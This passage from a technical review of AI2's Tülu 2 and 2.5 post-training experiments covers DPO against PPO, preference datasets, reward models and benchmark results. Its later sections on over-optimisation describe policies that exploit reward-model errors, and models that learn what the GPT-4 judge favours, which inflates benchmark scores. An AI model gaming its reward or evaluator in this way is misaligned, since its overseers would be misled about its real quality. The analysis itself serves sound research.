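| TyDiQA | 46.4 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 53.6 | 35.8 |
| HumanEval | 36.9 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
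| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average of the seven tests above | 54.7 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.30 | 6.27 | 6.70 | 7.00 | 7.49 | 7.89 |

At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89, the best of any open model at the time. But the average of the seven tests other than MT-Bench fell from 73.8 to 72.1, entirely because TyDiQA dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. The other six tests rose by a point on average, but only because of the gain on AlpacaEval, as the remaining five fell by an average of half a point.

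Nearly half of the MT-Bench gain came from its ten reasoning questions, where the grade rose from 5.5 to 7.0. GPT-4 grades reasoning poorly, and scores fell slightly on GSM8K and BBH, the two reasoning tests with stored answers. The higher grade may therefore reflect better-looking answers more than better reasoning.

Ivison and colleagues interpreted the TyDiQA result as a loss of multilingual ability, and noted that both their instruction data and UltraFeedback are mostly English. Longer answers may also have contributed, because extra words lower TyDiQA's word-overlap score. DPO lengthened the 7B, 13B and 70B models' AlpacaEval answers by 15%, 37% and 40%, and their TyDiQA scores fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points respectively. Three models are too few to settle whether length mattered, and scores for each language would help. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added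 100,000 multilingual prompts to the instruction data and about 32,000 to the preference data. Their main test suite had no multilingual test, so its scores don't show whether this solved the problem.

### GPT-4 as both rater and judge

GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. DPO could therefore have raised the scores on both benchmarks by training the models to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly, including long ones. Lambert called this a "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination" in the Interconnects post. In a December 2023 post on AI2's site, Ivison and colleagues acknowledged that the scores might be inflated.

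The AlpacaEval results support that suspicion. Tülu 2+DPO 70B had a win rate of 95.1%, compared with 91.2% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, which used the same judge, GPT-4 scored higher, with 9.18 to Tülu's 7.89.

UltraFeedback also contains prompts from TruthfulQA, so training on it exposes a model to some of the test's questions. Ivison and colleagues therefore left TruthfulQA out of their DPO comparisons. AI2's *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2+DPO 70B*, which describes a later model built with the same recipe, does report TruthfulQA scores. DPO on UltraFeedback raised that model's score from 59.7 to 78.3, but the overlap makes the gain poor evidence of greater truthfulness.

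### The verdict of human voters

To get a judgment that didn't depend on GPT-4, LMSYS added Tülu 2+DPO 70B to Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues published these ratings in December 2023:

| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June version) | 1153 | 11,944 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June version) | 1112 | 15,974 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (March version) | 1106 | – |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 1105 | 2,922 |
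| Yi-34B-Chat | 1102 | 3,123 |
| WizardLM-70B | 1096 | 5,865 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 1069 | 8,659 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 1045 | 8,412 |

Tülu ranked sixth among the 16 models in the post's main table and first among those with open weights. AI2 said in its December post that Tülu was the best open model tested and had the same rating as the March version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two ratings were almost the same, at 1105 for Tülu and 1106 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The June version was rated 7 points higher than Tülu, which means Tülu would get 49% of the votes against it.

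With 2,922 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points. Tülu's rating is therefore too close to those of both GPT-3.5 versions to show which model was better, and its 3-point lead over Yi-34B-Chat, a model half its size, is also too small. Its 36-point lead over Llama-2-70B-chat is more reliable and corresponds to an expected 55% share of the votes between the two. Meta had built Llama-2-70B-chat from the same base model, using its own data and preference training.

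The votes partly answer the circularity objection. People liked the model about as much as GPT-3.5, so its high scores weren't just an artefact of the judge. But the ratings predict that voters would prefer GPT-4 to Tülu 57% of the time, whereas AlpacaEval had ranked Tülu higher. The post also gives no rating for the 70B model before DPO, so the votes can't show how much of its appeal came from DPO.

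### Cheaper training with QLoRA

The team also tested QLoRA, a cheaper substitute for full instruction tuning. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, with the rank $r$ as their shorter dimension, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, so a 70B model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. In AI2's tests, QLoRA came close to full tuning on MMLU but trailed it on AlpacaEval by 17.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 8.0 at 70 billion. The paper reports an average gap of 2.4 points at 70 billion, but the individual scores give 1.4, because the fully tuned model's average should be 72.4, not 73.4.

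Later research suggests that better settings would have narrowed the gap. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared the two methods on Tülu 3's instruction data and other datasets. LoRA matched full tuning when it covered all layers, had a high enough rank for the dataset and used about ten times the learning rate. AI2's QLoRA runs covered all layers, but at 7 and 13 billion parameters they used only five times the full-tuning rate. At 70 billion, where the gap was smallest, they used ten times the rate. The rank may also have been too low. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Llama 2 7B in which rank 64, the rank AI2 used, performed worse than full instruction tuning, while rank 256 matched it.

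The software is another possible cause. AI2 ran QLoRA with its Open-Instruct code and full tuning with separate code for TPUs. Lambert and colleagues later found that instruction-tuned models from Open-Instruct scored lower than those trained on TPUs, largely because of how a common library averaged the loss. When the library processed a batch in pieces, it weighted every example equally, rather than every token. A token in a 10-token answer counted ten times as much as one in a 100-token answer. If the 2023 runs had the same fault, it would have given less weight to tokens in long answers, which is where QLoRA did worst.

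Newer studies disagree about how far LoRA falls short of full tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that full tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but that LoRA achieved a median 98% of full tuning's improvement. Like the Thinking Machines study, theirs mainly measured loss on held-out text, which can miss problems in long answers. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much larger gap in conversations that follow multi-step procedures. On insurance claims, a judge model gave LoRA at rank 128 a task-success score of 2.10, compared with 4.47 for full tuning.

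### Code Tülu 2

For Code Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues trained Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on code, on the V2 mixture. The 7B model scored 68.9 on HumanEval, equal to Tülu 2+DPO 70B and far above the 36.9 of the ordinary Tülu 2 7B. Most of that advantage came from the base model, since Code Llama scored 58.7 before any instruction tuning. But Code Tülu 2 7B did worse than the ordinary 7B model on MMLU (43.7 against 50.4) and had a lower AlpacaEval win rate (58.0% against 73.9%). Meta's Code Llama-Instruct had a lower average score than Code Tülu 2 at every size but a higher AlpacaEval win rate.

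### V2 on newer base models

AI2 later repeated the Tülu 2 recipe on Llama 3.1, where the V2 instruction data was less effective. Training on V2 had raised Llama 2 70B's scores from 55.5 to 73.0 on GSM8K and from 66.0 to 68.4 on BBH. According to AI2's model card, it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's scores from 85.5 to 83.5 on GSM8K and from 82.9 to 78.5 on BBH. Much of V2 was apparently no longer useful to the stronger base model. DPO still helped, raising GSM8K to 88.5 and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 13.2% to 24.8%.

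Lambert and colleagues used V2 as the baseline for the Tülu 3 mixture, which has 939,344 prompts. Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters averaged 48.3 across twelve tests when instruction-tuned on V2 and 60.1 when tuned on the new mixture. The 70-billion-parameter models averaged 63.6 and 72.6. The two 8B models scored almost the same on MMLU (61.8 and 62.1), but the V2 model scored much lower on competition mathematics (14.0 against 31.5) and on requests with exact constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs (42.3 against 72.8).

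Tülu 3 reused some V2 instructions, with added constraints, for its later training stages. It dropped ShareGPT, V2's largest component, because the people who posted those conversations had never agreed to their use in training. AI2 released the original 70B model under its ImpACT licence for low-risk artefacts, while the model card for the Llama 3.1 version lists both Apache 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence.

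### Selecting the data automatically

The team had chosen V2's sources by hand and then sampled many of them at random. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automated selection methods could do better. Each method chose from the full versions of V2's source datasets, a pool of 5.8 million examples, and picked as many as V2 contains.

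The best method, RDS+, runs each example through Llama 2 7B and averages the model's internal activations into one vector. It does the same for a small set of sample questions from the target tests. It then cycles through the questions, each time adding the unused example whose vector is most similar to the question's, until the dataset is full.

A Llama 2 7B model trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 50.9 over seven tests, about the same as training on the entire pool. V2 averaged 49.5, and a random sample balanced across sources averaged 47.5. Most of the other selection methods did worse than the random sample. The advantage over V2 came entirely from GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and V2 22.7. V2 averaged slightly higher on the other six tests, 53.9 to 53.5. For GSM8K, RDS+ favours chain-of-thought examples, the kind of data that V2 had cut. Each score comes from a single training run,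 so the small overall lead is uncertain.

Researchers have since often used the V2 pool to test selection methods, including the one in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025). In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues used the pool to compare ways of picking 500 to 10,000 examples for one task. A gradient-based method, which estimates how training on an example would change the model's performance on the task, beat RDS+ on three of five tests. The benefit of careful selection shrank as the datasets grew, and random samples often did as well as popular methods. On a newer pool of instruction data, RDS+ matched or beat the gradient-based method.

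## June 2024: Tülu 2.5 compares preference data, DPO and PPO

The Tülu 2 team adopted DPO and UltraFeedback without testing the alternatives. For Tülu 2.5, Ivison and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Tülu 2 13B and varied four parts of preference training, one at a time: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that PPO answers during training. They concluded that the four rank in that order of importance. The results support ranking data first, but the other three mostly changed the overall average by about a point or less, too little to rank them reliably.

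The team scored each model on eleven benchmarks. Apart from AlpacaEval 2, four had not appeared in the earlier Tülu papers:

- HumanEval+ adds test cases to HumanEval.
- MBPP+ asks for short Python programs.
- XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 that only look unsafe, and checks whether the model refuses the right ones.
- IFEval sets constraints that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.

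The suite had no multilingual test. It therefore couldn't show whether preference training still caused the steep TyDiQA losses seen in Tülu 2.

The overall score is an average over six categories, so the benchmarks don't count equally. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in its category and makes up a sixth of the score, while GSM8K shares the reasoning category with BBH and makes up a twelfth.

### Fourteen preference datasets

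The table shows DPO results for each dataset. UltraFeedback appears twice because the team tried two ways of choosing its preference pairs. The table leaves out scores for factual knowledge (MMLU), which stayed within a point of the starting model's every time.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
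| None (Tülu 2 13B) | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | People | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
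| Votes from Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
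| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | AI | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback did best, and half of its 4.2-point gain came from a higher score on TruthfulQA. Overlap with that test can't explain the gain, because the team had removed the overlapping prompts from this version of the dataset.

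In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for individual qualities. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate scores worked better than using the overall score (61.0 against 60.3). HelpSteer also has per-aspect scores, and it performed as well as HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues recommended per-aspect scoring on this evidence, but only the UltraFeedback comparison tests both scoring methods on the same set of answers, and the difference there is small.

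The advantage of AI-labelled data is also hard to attribute to the labels, since the datasets have different prompts and answers. The closest comparison is between the two AlpacaFarm sets. Training on GPT-4's labels gave an average score of 56.9 and training on human labels gave 56.2, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels.

The Chatbot Arena votes produced the two lowest averages, entirely because of low safety scores. Without safety, the 2023 votes would rank fourth among the 14 datasets, behind only Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues suggested that Arena visitors generally prefer more toxic answers. Visitors may also have voted against refusals, which would lower the XSTest score without making the model's language more toxic. The combined safety score can't distinguish between these explanations.

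### Learning from weak answers

The team also split UltraFeedback into strong, middle and weak groups, based on the models that had written the answers. The strong group included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the weak group included Alpaca 7B and Falcon-40B. From each group they built 10,000 pairs, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. DPO on the three groups gave averages of 57.3 (strong), 58.1 (middle) and 57.5 (weak). Using answers from stronger models did not improve the results, and Ivison and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's choices between the answers mattered more than the quality of the answers.

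That fits the DPO loss, which depends on the contrast between two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Instruction tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

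A simpler experiment showed that DPO can push a model far beyond its training examples. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After the team trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1 per answer. The same process could turn a modest preference for longer answers into a large increase in length, which may be part of what happened in Tülu 2.

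The next test applied the idea to Tülu 3, whose original preference data used answers from large models and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. In the new data, every chosen answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from the 1.5B version. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9. The preference labels therefore don't need to come from a strong model either, as long as the chosen answers are better on average.

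Answer quality still matters to some extent. Pairs from Qwen's 1.5B and 0.5B models, both much weaker than the model being trained, raised the average only to 59.3. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The two pairings that made the model worse both taught it to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of slightly smaller models, so DPO may have been training the model away from answers better than its own.

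### DPO against PPO

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and trained its policy on the prompts from those pairs. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
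| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points overall, and the paper reports the difference as statistically significant. The category results are less consistent. PPO's mean lead of 2.3 points on safety comes from the Arena data, and without that data PPO is slightly behind DPO. Much of its lead on coding comes from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO lowered the score well below the starting model's 45.1 and PPO left it roughly unchanged. On Nectar, PPO also improved truthfulness much less than DPO did. PPO may have changed the model less on those two datasets. With UltraFeedback,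 though, it scored higher than DPO in five of the six categories.

Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step without being shown how, which may explain PPO's better reasoning scores.

The size of PPO's lead over DPO is uncertain. An appendix lists PPO's score as 61.7, not 62.2, for what it describes as the same UltraFeedback set-up. With that score, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback drops from 1.2 points to 0.7, and its mean lead across the five datasets drops to 0.6. For Llama 3 8B, one sentence in the paper describes DPO as performing better than PPO, but the table shows PPO ahead, 64.9 to 64.1. The sentence is probably a mistake, since it also describes the trend as matching the other experiments.

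Training on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus ten hours for PPO's reward model. The team made PPO five times faster by generating answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64. This meant that the policy learned from some answers generated by a slightly older version of itself. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

### Later comparisons of the algorithms

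AI2 did not reproduce PPO's win in its next results. Lambert and colleagues took an early version of Tülu 3 that averaged 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the average to 55.2, and PPO lowered it to 54.5 or 55.5, depending on the KL penalty. Length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, gave the best result, 57.3. In a later and larger comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, compared with DPO's four hours on one. The team hadn't tuned the reward model and said more effort might have improved PPO, but they chose DPO for preference training.

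In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO model that outscored Tülu 3 8B DPO, which averaged 60.3 on their tests. They tried 17 reward models and kept the best checkpoint across various settings, so their result shows what PPO can reach after an extensive search over reward models and settings.

Part of PPO's advantage may come from training on answers the model has just generated. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying how often the model generated new answers for DPO during training. It also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to one prompt instead of using a value model. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4. DPO reached 53.7 with answers generated once, before training, and 58.7 with new answers at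 every step, close to GRPO's 58.1. Refreshing the answers only every 100 steps worked just as well (58.9). In this experiment, refreshing the answers during training mattered much more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses.

A separate reward model may help too. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identifies explicit reward modelling as a substantial factor in the gap between training on fixed preference pairs and training that collects new ones.

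Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical reason. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A DPO policy has to encode the same preference in its probability for every token, which also depends on how the reference model would continue from there. That is a harder function to learn from limited data. They prove this for an artificial task with two-token answers, in which only $k$ of $d$ possible features affect the reward. With $n$ pairs, the errors scale as

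$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

Under the theory, DPO wins when the reward model is too limited to represent the true preferences but the policy is not, because PPO would then optimise the wrong target; PPO wins when only the policy is too limited. Shi and colleagues cite the Tülu 2.5 results as an example of PPO winning with a good reward model. The theory could also fit Tülu 3's weaker PPO results with an untuned reward model, but nobody has measured how limited the reward model and policy were in either case.

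Model size may also matter. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems with eight algorithms. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO scored 58.0 on GSM8K, and DPO scored 49.1. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, was the worst preference method at that size (38.7) but the best at 7 billion (85.8, against DPO's 83.9). On general benchmarks, the methods differed by less than half a point at 1.5 billion parameters. None of the online methods was PPO with a learned reward model, and Li did not run them at 7 billion. Still, SimPO's change in rank suggests that a ranking found at 13 billion parameters may not hold at other sizes.

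### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison and colleagues tried to improve PPO with better reward models. They trained models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, one of each size on UltraFeedback alone and one of each on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They first tested the reward models directly, using RewardBench and a best-of-16 test. RewardBench checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. In the best-of-16 test, they used the reward model to pick one of 16 answers from Tülu 2 13B and scored that answer on the benchmarks.

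| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Training the 13B reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with that reward model was slightly worse. Only the 70B UltraFeedback reward model improved the final average. The gain was 0.6 points, and about 0.4 of that came from GSM8K. If the team still used 200 GSM8K questions, the rise from 53 to 58 on that test amounts to ten more correct answers, or about one standard error.

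PPO also seems to have captured only part of the larger reward model's potential benefit. When that model picked the best of 16 answers, GSM8K accuracy was 67.0%, nine points higher than after PPO.

Malik and colleagues found the same mismatch with a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated with best-of-16 results at 0.87. In their PPO experiments, very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test all led to about the same final performance.

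The exceptions were reward models with a different lineage from the policy, such as one built on Meta's Llama Instruct and used to train a Tülu model. These could score highly on the benchmark and still produce poor policies. Lineage can't explain the Tülu 2.5 results, since all four reward models started from Tülu 2, but it can make the top model on a leaderboard the wrong choice for a particular training run.

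### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while its real quality falls. The KL penalty limits this.

Under the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.2, then with β = 0.05, the value used for the 13B reward models, the error makes that answer $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely relative to the others. With β = 0.0325, the value used for the 70B reward models, the factor is about 470. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a lower β still gives errors more influence.

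When Ivison and colleagues lowered β, overall performance dropped sharply with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model. The 70B reward model tolerated lower values, as expected if it makes fewer errors that PPO can exploit. However, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest at the lowest β, even as GSM8K scores fell. GPT-4 had again both rated the preference data and judged the benchmark, so following the reward model more closely also meant producing responses that GPT-4 preferred.

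Longer training had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising over three passes through the prompts, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints, peaked halfway through the first pass, and scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, peaked at the end of that pass. A team that watched only AlpacaEval would have missed both declines and kept training.

### Training prompts and answer checking

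Because PPO needs only prompts, it can be used to train a particular skill. Ivison and colleagues used the prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70B reward model and raised the GSM8K score from 46 to 62. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, probably because it was inaccurate on unfamiliar problems.

To train a general model, the team used Tülu 2 70B to find mathematics and coding prompts in several collections, then mixed them with the UltraFeedback prompts. The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper says only that mixed prompts did not help, and doesn't explain the much larger drop on Llama 3 8B.

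GSM8K's training problems come with correct answers, so a reward model's opinion is unnecessary there. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a program that checks the answer, a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective and the KL penalty stay the same, but the reward becomes

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

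They ran PPO with this reward after DPO, on about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH) and instructions with checkable constraints. In the 8B model, GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. The average over all tests rose by only 0.4 points, partly because the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70B model's scores barely changed. In the 405B model, DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3.

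Adding a reward model's scores to the correctness reward made results worse, but a reward model was still useful as the starting point for PPO's value model.

Over-optimisation still occurred with answer checking. With a weak KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score on the other tests usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. The model gets the full reward for a correct final number, whatever else has changed in it. Open-ended requests, such as advice or creative writing, often have no answer that a program can check.
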